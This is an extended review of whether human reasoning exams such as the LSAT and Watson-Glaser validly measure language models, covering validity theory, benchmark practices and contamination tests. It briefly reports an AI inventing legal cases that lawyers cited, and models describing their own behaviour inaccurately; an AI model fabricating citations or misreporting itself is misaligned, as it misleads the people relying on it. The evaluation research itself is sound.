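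Mitchell's other example took much longer to work out. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later a second group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top, but only in the helping scenes. When they made it bounce in the pushing scenes instead, the babies preferred the pusher. The original team's lead author disputed this explanation in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI evaluation has far too little of this back-and-forth.

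In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) draw their ideas for controls from how developers train language models. They compare this to explaining an animal's abilities by the problems it had to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which hide thousands of seeds, have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on hidden food. Language models were trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to make more errors when the correct answer was an improbable string of words, even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

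One such task was to decode a message in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when they were probable sentences and 13% when they were improbable. It also did better with a shift of 13 places than with a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times less common online. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a 13-place shift, but when the same sentence had a 12-place shift, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A test written for people would be unlikely to check for this kind of mistake. However, McCoy and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, and they suspect that people have milder versions of the same weaknesses.

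McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tasks with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. At first, o1 seemed to sort words equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but this was a ceiling effect, the loss of information when most scores are near the maximum. When the researchers used only words beginning with the letter *i*, o1 did better at alphabetical order, the more common task. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these percentages don't show how well current ones would do. But a score of 98% or 99% on the LSAT also has a ceiling effect, because it leaves very few errors to learn from.

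Soon after GPT-4 came out, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the use of professional exams to evaluate models in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They argue that a model has read so many similar questions that it can answer even a new one with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. They also argue that professional exams overemphasize subject knowledge, which is what models are best at, and underemphasize the skills of the job. The objection about knowledge hardly applies to the Watson-Glaser or the LSAT, which supply the facts in the passage, but the one about shallow reasoning does. If it is right, models should do worse on questions unlike those in their training data. The April 2025 LSAT could not test this because its questions, though new, were of familiar types.

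### Right answers by unfamiliar routes

Personality questionnaires are easy for Sühr and colleagues to criticize because they have no correct answers, so a model's score is useless if the human theory behind the test doesn't fit the model. An LSAT question has the same correct answer for a person and a model. A model that gets 76 out of 77 right therefore has some ability, even if it isn't the one that a score of 180 indicates in a student.

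In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against dismissing a model's ability because the model reaches its answers in a non-human way, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. A model with a general method for addition would be competent at it even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that had only memorized a table of sums would not, since it would fail on any sum not in the table. They accept human abilities as a starting point when looking for abilities in models, but not as a requirement.

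They also want critics to examine models' failures as carefully as their successes. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A right answer doesn't show whether the method behind it is general, so critics can accept all this and still doubt the score. Clever Hans, a horse, answered arithmetic questions correctly by reading his questioners' cues. McCoy and colleagues add that a question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so accurate test-takers give the same answers whatever method they use. Mitchell's group tested o3 and two other reasoning models on puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new one.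 When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people. Some of the models' rules were about the numbers that represented colours in their version of the puzzles, and people never saw those numbers.

The dispute continues over letter puzzles, such as how *pqrs* should change if *abc* changes to *abd*. Mitchell and Martha Lewis found that people could still solve such puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, while GPT models did much worse. Defenders of the models replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which these models did badly without a tool, and Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. The explanation is reasonable as long as it makes a prediction that could fail, namely that the models should recover when given a counting tool.

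The argument from calibration shows that human tests have not been validated for models, which is weaker than showing that they fail validation. Sühr and colleagues report a failed check for personality but none for logical reasoning. Their conclusion that exams "likely lose their validity" with models therefore goes further than their evidence, and so does the word "stop" in their title. They place the burden of proof on whoever interprets the score, which is fair, and they warn that unsupported interpretations encourage misplaced trust. Their example is three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented, but they give no evidence that the lawyers trusted the AI because of an exam score.

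### Tests built for models

Sühr and colleagues call for AI-specific tests but do not offer one, and they list problems that researchers would have to solve first. One is whether a model counts as a single test-taker or as a whole population, since its answers vary and it can adopt many personas. Another is what a representative sample of models would be, when many of the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard derive from very few originals. New models may also appear faster than anyone can recalibrate a test. But researchers can alter a model's training data or internal settings and see whether its scores change as the theory predicts. Such experiments could supply the causal evidence that Borsboom requires, which is much harder to get from people.

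Wang and colleagues describe how researchers might identify a construct from expert opinion or from patterns in models' results, write items for it, and check the scores against outcomes such as user satisfaction. The construct need not matter much in people. One of their candidates is confabulation, the production of false information, which is common in models but occurs in people mainly with certain neurological conditions. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), proposes testing how well a system acquires new skills, because developers can build solutions to familiar tasks into a system. *Embers of Autoregression* suggests a critical-thinking item made of two arguments with the same structure, one on a much-discussed topic with a predictable conclusion and the other on an obscure topic with a surprising one.

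Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) mainly want to borrow the statistical methods of human testing, although the title of their paper, *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, seems to suggest that the tests do transfer. They would estimate the difficulty of each item from models' own answers, because a task that is hard for people may be trivial for a model, while models have wrongly answered questions that are easy for people, such as whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger. They leave open whether AI will eventually need a "Machine Psychometrics" of its own. A Watson-Glaser test recalibrated in this way could be used to compare models with one another, but its scores would no longer correspond to human percentiles.

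Building a test around models doesn't guarantee that it is valid either. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The models' answers formed five consistent traits, all with reliabilities of at least .93. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' actual replies. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at only .09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. A reasoning test might do better, since it measures what a model can do instead of how it describes itself. But its makers would still have to compare the scores with something outside the test.

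## The case for validating each interpretation of a score

People who take a middle position share Messick and Kane's view that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so a score can support some statements about a model but not others. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The other two positions treat a human test as either keeping or losing its meaning when a model takes it.

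GPT-5 correctly answered 49 of the 50 logical-reasoning questions on the April 2025 LSAT. This score could be good evidence that it can answer LSAT questions but weak evidence that it reasons reliably on workplace tasks.

### Four claims from one score

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) split what people conclude from AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into separate inferences, each with its own conditions. Applying their approach to GPT-5's score of 49 out of 50 gives four claims, from the narrowest to the broadest.

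| Claim about | What it says of GPT-5 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | It would get about 98% of new LSAT logical-reasoning questions right | Enough questions, typical of the test and absent from the training data |
| Other tests | It would do about as well on other tests of argument, such as the Watson-Glaser | Its results on those tests, with their different formats and scoring |
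| Critical thinking | It is good at judging claims and arguments by reasons and evidence | A theory of the skill, tests of all its parts, the correlations that the theory predicts, and evidence of how the model reaches its answers |
| Work | A law firm can rely on its reasoning | Checks of finished work under the firm's own conditions, and an estimate of what errors would cost |

Ku's study supports the claim about new questions fairly well. GPT-5 got 49 out of 50 right, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%. It also got 99.1% of 633 older questions right, which narrows the range if it did not answer them from memory.

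The LSAT score is much weaker evidence about performance on other tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. When a team built a new collection by the same procedure, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. They conclude that ImageNet scores show which program is better, but not how often it will be right on other photographs. The same may be true of critical-thinking tests. GPT-5 might score well below 98% on a test by different writers and still beat the small models in Ku's study by a wide margin.

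Researchers don't have to validate the interpretations of a score in a fixed order. If a score reliably predicts a useful outcome, Salaudeen and colleagues would let people use it for that prediction even while theorists disagree about which skill it measures.

### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues want evaluators to state the claim first and then ask whether it is about a construct, such as reasoning, or a criterion. A criterion here is something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a particular exam.

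The evidence that matters most depends on what the evaluator claims the score shows. If the claim is about what the evaluator measured directly, the main concerns are whether the items cover it and whether the result holds in other settings. A claim about a different criterion also needs evidence that the score predicts that criterion. A claim about a construct needs the most evidence, including convergent and discriminant validity and a test structure that matches the theory. Evaluators should also consider what happens when people act on the score.

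Salaudeen and colleagues apply this approach to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it. They find reasonable support for the claim that a high-scoring model can answer questions of this kind, since experts wrote them and did much better on them than non-experts. A claim about scientific questions in general would also need evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other science exams, which the GPQA paper did not provide. The paper also did not show that GPQA measures reasoning and not just subject knowledge and memory. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by some of the same researchers, summarizes the method as checking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

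The method is hard to apply when there is no accepted outcome for a score to predict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the framework but leaves out criterion validity because its subject has no gold-standard measures. Critical thinking is a somewhat easier case, since teachers and lawyers judge arguments as part of their work and scores could be compared with their judgments. Those judgments are not a gold standard either, as Possin's complaints about the CLA's graders illustrate.

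### Sound studies that do not add up

The claim about work matters most to buyers, who may try to support it by combining several studies. Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a chain of inferences may not be well supported even if each step is.

In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in draft memos from a product that searches a legal database. Suppose the product misses a decisive case in 20% of its searches. A fifth of the finished memos would then have a serious defect, which neither study could have revealed because the legal questions required no search and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes the related point that a score is evidence only about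 the parts of the work that the scorer checked.

A chain can fail even when the studies cover the same systems and the same requests. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the memo still has a defect after a lawyer's review. The firm wants to know

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

One study may give P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, and another may give P(Z | D), how often defects survive review. But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), how often defects survive review *when they come from systems with that score*.

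Suppose 10% of a high-scoring system's drafts have a defect, and lawyers catch 90% of defects across all systems. The firm would expect 1% of the system's final memos to have a defect. But high-scoring systems might fail mostly by leaving out a case, which is hard to notice, while weaker ones invent citations, which are easy to catch. If lawyers caught only 40% of the high-scoring system's defects, 6% of its final memos would still have one.

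Reynolds points out that a firm can often skip the benchmark. It can run a sample of its own requests through the product and review procedure it plans to use, and count the defects in the final memos. The result could justify using the product for such requests but would not show that the model has a general ability to reason.

### Freiesleben's four steps

Anyone who claims that a model reasons well, and not only that it does a particular job well, has to define reasoning. This is why Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, which defines a construct by its nomological network.

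Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show that reasoning exists inside a model and causes its answers, as Borsboom's account requires. Researchers who study the insides of models have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben still thinks it too restrictive to conclude that only people have capabilities to measure, since a word like "reasoning" can help people describe and predict what a model does. Kane's account avoids the question of whether reasoning exists, but he accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network of theory to support them.

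Borsboom objects that psychologists' networks are rarely specific enough. Freiesleben replies that the problem may be practical, since it is hard to get the same people to take tests of many different abilities but easy to run many benchmarks on the same models.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the network. Before writing any questions, researchers list the tasks that make up reasoning, give each a weight, and state how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. Freiesleben starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, for example, but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers who start from whatever questions are available may leave out part of the construct.
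2. Build a test for each task. The items should represent the task and be independent of the models' training data. If two teams build separate tests of the same task, the scores should agree closely. Anyone who wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms should check that they predict how well models do that.
3. Check the expected correlations. Researchers combine the task scores into a reasoning score, calculate it for many models, and compare its correlations with those in the network. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also treats such correlations as the core of construct validity.
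4. Resolve conflicts. Where the results contradict the network, researchers revise the tests, the network or both, and repeat the earlier steps.

For critical thinking, the tasks might be the three in the Watson-Glaser. The network might predict that scores on them correlate strongly with finding flaws in LSAT arguments and weakly with recalling facts. Predicting the weak correlation would be riskier, because a large model with more training data may do better at both the Watson-Glaser tasks and recall.

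### When a prediction fails

Suppose models with high critical-thinking scores turn out to have poor working memory, although the theory predicts that the two go together. The critical-thinking test may be faulty, perhaps because its questions were in the models' training data. The memory test may be faulty, or the theory may be wrong about models. The prediction depends on both the theory and assumptions about the tests, so its failure doesn't show which of these is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

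Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark makers have only recently begun to validate their tests rigorously. This is sensible, but if researchers throw out every benchmark whose results conflict with the network, the remaining results will match it whether or not it is true of models. They could reduce this risk by checking a suspect test independently, such as with newly written questions, and by saying in advance which results would count against the network.

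The risk is more serious because the network comes from research on people. A critic can object that borrowing it assumes part of what researchers set out to show, that abilities are related to one another in models as they are in people. Freiesleben admits that this is a "non-trivial assumption", but argues that a mature theory developed for humans is a principled place to start. Using that theory also keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what people understand when they read that a model reasons.

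The borrowing is not circular as long as the predictions can fail. But revising the network changes what "reasoning" means. If researchers had to revise the network heavily to fit models, the score would no longer measure reasoning in the human sense, though readers would still understand the word that way.

### How benchmark makers validate their tests

Most benchmark makers do far less than either method requires. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its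 scoring and the conclusions drawn from it.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

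Even where the makers gave a definition, 47.8% of the definitions were of something whose meaning is contested.

These figures depend on what the papers report, and a benchmark can be good even if its makers never argued for it. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The coding was imprecise too, since when reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged only .524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Still, coding errors are unlikely to explain why so few papers used any statistics.

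Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend preparing for test items to end up in training data, using statistics to compare models, analysing the models' errors, and arguing for the benchmark's validity.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They accept it as a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems, but they are less satisfied with it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two skills.

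### Rewriting human items

Researchers can also keep the idea behind a human test and change its questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes six stages for such work: defining the goal, validating the instrument, designing the experiment, running it, analysing the results and reporting them. As in the ladder, stronger claims need more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts mainly has to show that it agrees with human coders. To claim that a model thinks as people do, a researcher would also have to alter its internal parts and show that its behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

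Lin gives three rules for adapting items. First, researchers should preserve an item's function in the theory rather than its wording, and remove anything that presupposes a human body or life. Second, they should prefer concrete situations and observable choices to self-descriptions. Third, they should rewrite well-known items in several versions with the same meaning and compare the results, rather than reuse the items verbatim. If a model does consistently better on one version, it may be recalling the answer from its training data.

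The library item, for example, could become a story about a hospital that changed its appointment reminders, as long as the evidence still favoured one cause without proving it. But the human norms can't be used for the new versions until people have taken them too. Even then, Lin requires evidence of measurement invariance before comparing the average scores of people and models.

Lin also wants researchers to study how a model reaches its answers. In one test, GPT-4 read stories in which someone makes a tactless remark. It failed when researchers asked whether the speaker had known the relevant fact, but succeeded when they asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known it or not. Its reasoning seems to have been sound, but it would not commit to an answer unless it was nearly certain. On the Watson-Glaser, similar caution could lead a model to answer "insufficient data" too often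 and get a lower score than its reasoning deserves.

### Validation and the lifetime of a model

Developers may replace a model before anyone has finished validating a test for it, a problem Lin calls "methodological half-life". A model can also change while keeping its name. Lin reports that Chen and colleagues found substantial shifts in GPT-4's performance on several benchmarks between its March and June 2023 versions. Test-makers can't safely assume that the next version of a model will reason much like the current one, as they usually can with successive years of graduates.

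The objection is weakest against narrow claims, since anyone with a set of new LSAT questions can quickly give them to a new model. Broader claims take longer to validate, but researchers don't have to start over each time. Lin proposes shared collections of validated instruments that they could adapt to newer models. If the expected correlations held across several generations of models, there would also be some reason to expect them in the next.

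Claims about work are harder to keep up to date because experts have to judge the results. The firm in Reynolds's example fixes the model version, search settings and review instructions before testing. Its evidence applies only to that combination, so it would have to test again whenever its supplier withdrew the model.

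## Whether models have already seen the test questions

If a model saw the test questions in training, its score doesn't support even the narrowest claim, that it would do as well on new questions of the same kind. Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to infer contamination from what is on the web and how the models behave.

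### How test questions reach training data

Developers take much of their training text from the web, so anything posted there may end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways test questions can get in. A developer may collect the official test file, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat the questions. Developers also train models on collections of questions and answers, which can contain test items, and some may include such items on purpose to raise a score.

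Worked solutions give a model more information than an answer key because they explain why each wrong option is wrong. LSAT Hacks' *LSAT Preptests* lists over 90 released tests, with links to explanations of their questions. A model may also have seen a test in translation, which a search for the English wording would miss. Pearson offers the Watson-Glaser in French, Dutch and Spanish as well as English. Published criticism can also expose test questions. When Possin argued in an article that the Watson-Glaser's key was wrong about the two hundred teenagers, he included the example and its official answer.

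### Which tests are most exposed

| Test | Questions in circulation | Scoring guide | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | More than 75 complete tests | Answer keys, plus explanations on preparation sites | No released test is ever used again |
| Ennis-Weir | The whole test, free online | Published with the test | None |
| Cornell, Levels X and Z | Complete tests on sale | On sale | Buyers have to pay |
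| Watson-Glaser | Imitations, and some items from older forms | Secret for the current items | Random selection from a bank on a secure server |

LSAC has promised to release a new LSAT and its answer key in every testing cycle. Four old tests are free, and a $120-a-year subscription gives access to more than 50. This is fair to applicants because released questions will never appear in the real exam, but a model that a researcher tests on an old LSAT may have already seen the questions.

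Prior exposure is a bigger problem for the Ennis-Weir because the test consists of a single letter. The education network Teach For All has a library entry, *The Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test*, that links to a copy on a public website. The publisher sold the test together with the manual, criteria and scoring sheet. Another site hosts the *Supplement to Test Manual*, which has norms and reliability figures. A model's training data may therefore include the letter, the faults that graders look for and the points for each. The Cornell tests are less open. In a 2019 price list, *Cornell Critical Thinking Tests*, each level costs $29.99 and the manual with the scoring information costs $8.99.

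The Watson-Glaser has the best protection. Only trained users may give it, and two takers are unlikely to get the same 40 items. But people who take it unsupervised at home only have to accept what Watson and Glaser call an "honesty contract", which can't stop anyone from copying questions. An item that leaked decades ago may also resemble a more recent one, because the publisher took the 1994 short form from a 1980 form and later built another form on it. Most of the questions in circulation are imitations. Assessment-Training.com, which has no connection with Pearson, advertises 367 Watson-Glaser practice questions on its page *TalentLens (Pearson)*.

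### Searching for copies

The simplest way to look for contamination is to search for the text of the questions. Reddy M and Karmakar did this in March 2026 for MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. They took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for the first 150 characters of each. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

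This method flagged 13.8% of the questions. Science and technology had the highest rate of any group of subjects, at 18.1%. The highest rate for a single subject was 66.7%, in philosophy, but that was only six of nine questions. Reddy M and Karmakar treat these figures as a lower bound because the method checks only a few search results and misses paraphrases. But a question can be on the web without having affected a model's answer.

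They then estimated how much contamination had raised the models' scores:

estimated gain = accuracy × share flagged × 0.4

With an accuracy of 0.74 and 13.8% of questions flagged, the gain is 0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.041, or about four percentage points. The factor of 0.4 is fixed, which amounts to assuming that the models would have scored about 30 points lower on the flagged questions if they had not seen them. The formula doesn't compare the models' accuracy on the flagged questions with their accuracy on the others, so it would have given four points even if contamination had made no difference.

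### Rewording the questions

If a model relies on familiar wording, it should do worse when the wording changes. For another 100 MMLU questions, Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o write a paraphrase and an indirect version, which described important things by a property or event instead of naming them. Six models, including GPT-4o, answered all three versions. Their average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

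Reddy M and Karmakar's claim that a model relying purely on reasoning would have lost nothing is doubtful, because the indirect versions add a step. The reader has to work out what the question is about before answering it, so people might lose points too. GPT-4o also wrote the new versions, which gave it an unfair advantage. It scored 9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, while two of the other models lost about 14. The size of the average loss is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by subject gives 66.0% for the originals, which implies a loss of 11.5 points.

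Paraphrasing is even riskier with critical-thinking items, where the answer can depend on a single word. Changing "some" to "most" in an LSAT argument may remove the flaw the test taker is supposed to find. People would need to check every reworded item against the answer key before a lower score could count as evidence that the model had memorized the originals.

### Filling in missing words

A model that has memorized a question should be able to fill in a missing part of it. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this in two ways. In the first, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden text. In the second, they removed the longest important word from the question. They flagged a question if the model restored the word exactly or produced at least half the words of the hidden option. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the 513 questions.

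The result looks alarming mainly because the paper compares it with random guessing. The paper puts the chance of guessing a missing word at about 0.002%, as if a model were equally likely to pick any word in the language. But anyone who knows some biology can complete "Which gas do plants take in during ____?" without having seen the question. Wrong options can be predictable too. If three options are "I only", "II only" and "both", the fourth is probably "neither". A much better comparison would be the same exercise on newly written questions in the same style.

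The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest a fault in the scoring. It got 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet it missed very few LSAT questions in Ku's study. It never restored a missing word exactly, while the other five models did so at least half the time, but its 77% rate of partial matches on the options was the highest. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the meaning of the questions without the wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program treated its long reasoning trace as its answer. A trace would never be identical to one missing word, but it could easily contain half the words of a short option. Leaving DeepSeek-R1 out changes the averages very little. The average loss on the indirect versions becomes 7.7 points, and the average share of questions flagged becomes 71.7%.

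The method would work better on some critical-thinking tests than on others. Every inference item in the Watson-Glaser has the same five options, so restoring a missing one isn't evidence that a model has seen the test. LSAT options are whole sentences, and a model that reproduced several of them exactly would almost certainly have seen the test.

### What a clean result shows

Other detection methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which tend to be higher for text it was trained on. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), current methods can't consistently verify whether a model has seen a benchmark. One method can work on small sets of questions, but only with a comparison set of very similar questions that the model has definitely not seen. Critical-thinking tests are very small sets, and the Ennis-Weir has only one letter to examine. *EvalSafetyGap*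 (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a finding that depends on the method and the researcher's access, not as evidence that the training data was clean.

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by using questions that appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff, as Ku did with the April 2025 LSAT. LSAC regularly releases new questions. If the cutoff is accurate, the model can't have memorized those exact questions, though it may have memorized older ones that closely resemble them. Similarly, Pearson recommends retesting people who take the Watson-Glaser at home, this time under supervision and with different questions. A much lower second score is a reason to investigate the first. A model's lower score on new questions is also only a warning sign, because the new questions may be harder.

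### Tax cases with new numbers

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, used both a contamination test and altered questions. The questions came from SARA, a public set of short tax cases with the relevant statutes. In some cases the model must say whether a statement follows from the facts and the law, and in others it must calculate the tax.

To measure contamination, they gave each model a quiz in which it had to pick out the original wording of a SARA case from among slightly reworded copies. Models may prefer certain positions in a list, so the researchers first ran the quiz with no original in it. They then put the original in positions that the model had rarely chosen, and corrected for chance:

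κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model chose the original, and p_e is how often it chose that position when no original was there. A model that chose a position 10% of the time without the original and 64% of the time with it would get (0.64 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.60, which they report as 60% contamination. This doesn't mean the model had seen 60% of the cases. A good model might also recognize some originals because they read more naturally than the copies, which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote.

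The table shows the quiz results and each model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions that required arithmetic. The researchers made the altered versions by changing the numbers in the cases, the statutes or both.

| Model | Contamination (%) | Original | New case numbers | New statute numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0 | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1–73.0 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
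| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0 | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57.0 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

Newer models were generally more contaminated and more accurate on the original cases. Kordjamshidi and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that contamination caused the accuracy. Newer models have had more chances to train on SARA, but they are also better at most things, so contamination and accuracy would rise together even if neither affected the other. The pattern also has exceptions. GPT-5.2 was more contaminated than GPT-5.1 but did worse on the full set of yes-or-no questions, at 89.7% against 93.8%.

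The altered cases are better evidence, because remembering the original answer does not help with them. When the case numbers changed, the strongest models' scores fell from 95–99% to 83–86%, while those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did not fall. One would expect this if memory had raised the stronger models' scores. But the yes-or-no questions are a poor measure of how well a model calculates tax. With both sets of numbers changed, GPT-4o beat Gemini 3 Pro by five points on these questions, yet when the models had to state the exact tax, GPT-4o was right 15% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 73%. Some of the altered questions may also have been harder, since the researchers made false statements by raising or lowering the correct tax by only 1% to 5%.

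Asking for exact amounts avoids that problem. When the case numbers changed, eight of the nine strongest models lost between 4 and 12 points on this task, and Claude Opus 4 gained 2. Memory probably raised the original scores, but by less than the yes-or-no results suggest. Rewording the cases without changing the numbers made little difference, so a paraphrase test alone might not have revealed this effect.

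### Puzzles where the familiar answer is wrong

The most direct test for memory is to alter a well-known question so that its usual answer is wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The usual answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes after Sunday.

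Nine models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred people did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest drop, from 99% to 30%.

A model might fail an altered riddle only because it has learned that riddles usually have a trick. To test for memory of particular riddles, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. A general expectation of tricks doesn't easily explain this pattern, although that expectation may also be stronger for famous riddles.

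Fascendini and colleagues ran the models without extended thinking, so their experiment doesn't show how well the same models do when they write out their reasoning. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) included reasoning models in *PHANTOM RECALL*, for which they wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot day without using a bridge or getting any fur wet. The obvious answer is that the river is frozen, but the heat makes it more likely that the dog is bald. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the variations, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, though the leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace, solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed.

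*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on famous puzzles changed to be trivially easy. As a control, it also moved the easy versions into new settings with the same logic. All the models did better in the new settings, so they could solve the problems, but the familiar wording misled them. When o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got an easy version wrong, they usually gave the answer to the original puzzle.

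Some current reasoning models still struggle with such puzzles, but not all do. On the trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about 3 points, and Claude still missed about a fifth of the questions. Extended thinking also made Claude 20 points worse at one kind of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, got 91% of the altered riddles right, more than the people did. Developers have released stronger models since these studies, but testing them on the same riddles would not be conclusive, because the riddles and their answers are now public too.

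### Recall and practice

A model that recalls an answer doesn't need to reason about the question, but one that has practised on thousands of similar questions may have learned a method that works on new ones. People also practise for the LSAT, with old tests that LSAC sells. Nobody calls an applicant's score invalid for that reason, partly because the studies that link LSAT scores to law school grades presumably include many applicants who practised.

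Altered questions can help distinguish recall from practice. Someone who has learned to find flaws in arguments should notice when the flaw is gone, whereas someone who remembers the answer will name the flaw anyway. But practice can lead to the same mistake, since a solver who has seen many riddles may look for a trick that isn't there. Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that expecting a trick is reasonable, given how riddles usually work, but reply that the model has still failed to check whether *this* question has one. Their reply is convincing for critical thinking, because the skill consists of judging the argument one has been given.

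Recall is a more serious problem because it weakens even the claim that the model would do as well on new questions. A high score on the Ennis-Weir is therefore very weak evidence about any model that may have read the letter and its scoring sheet. Using new questions largely solves this problem, and the April 2025 LSAT results suggest that recall is not the main reason strong models do well on that test.

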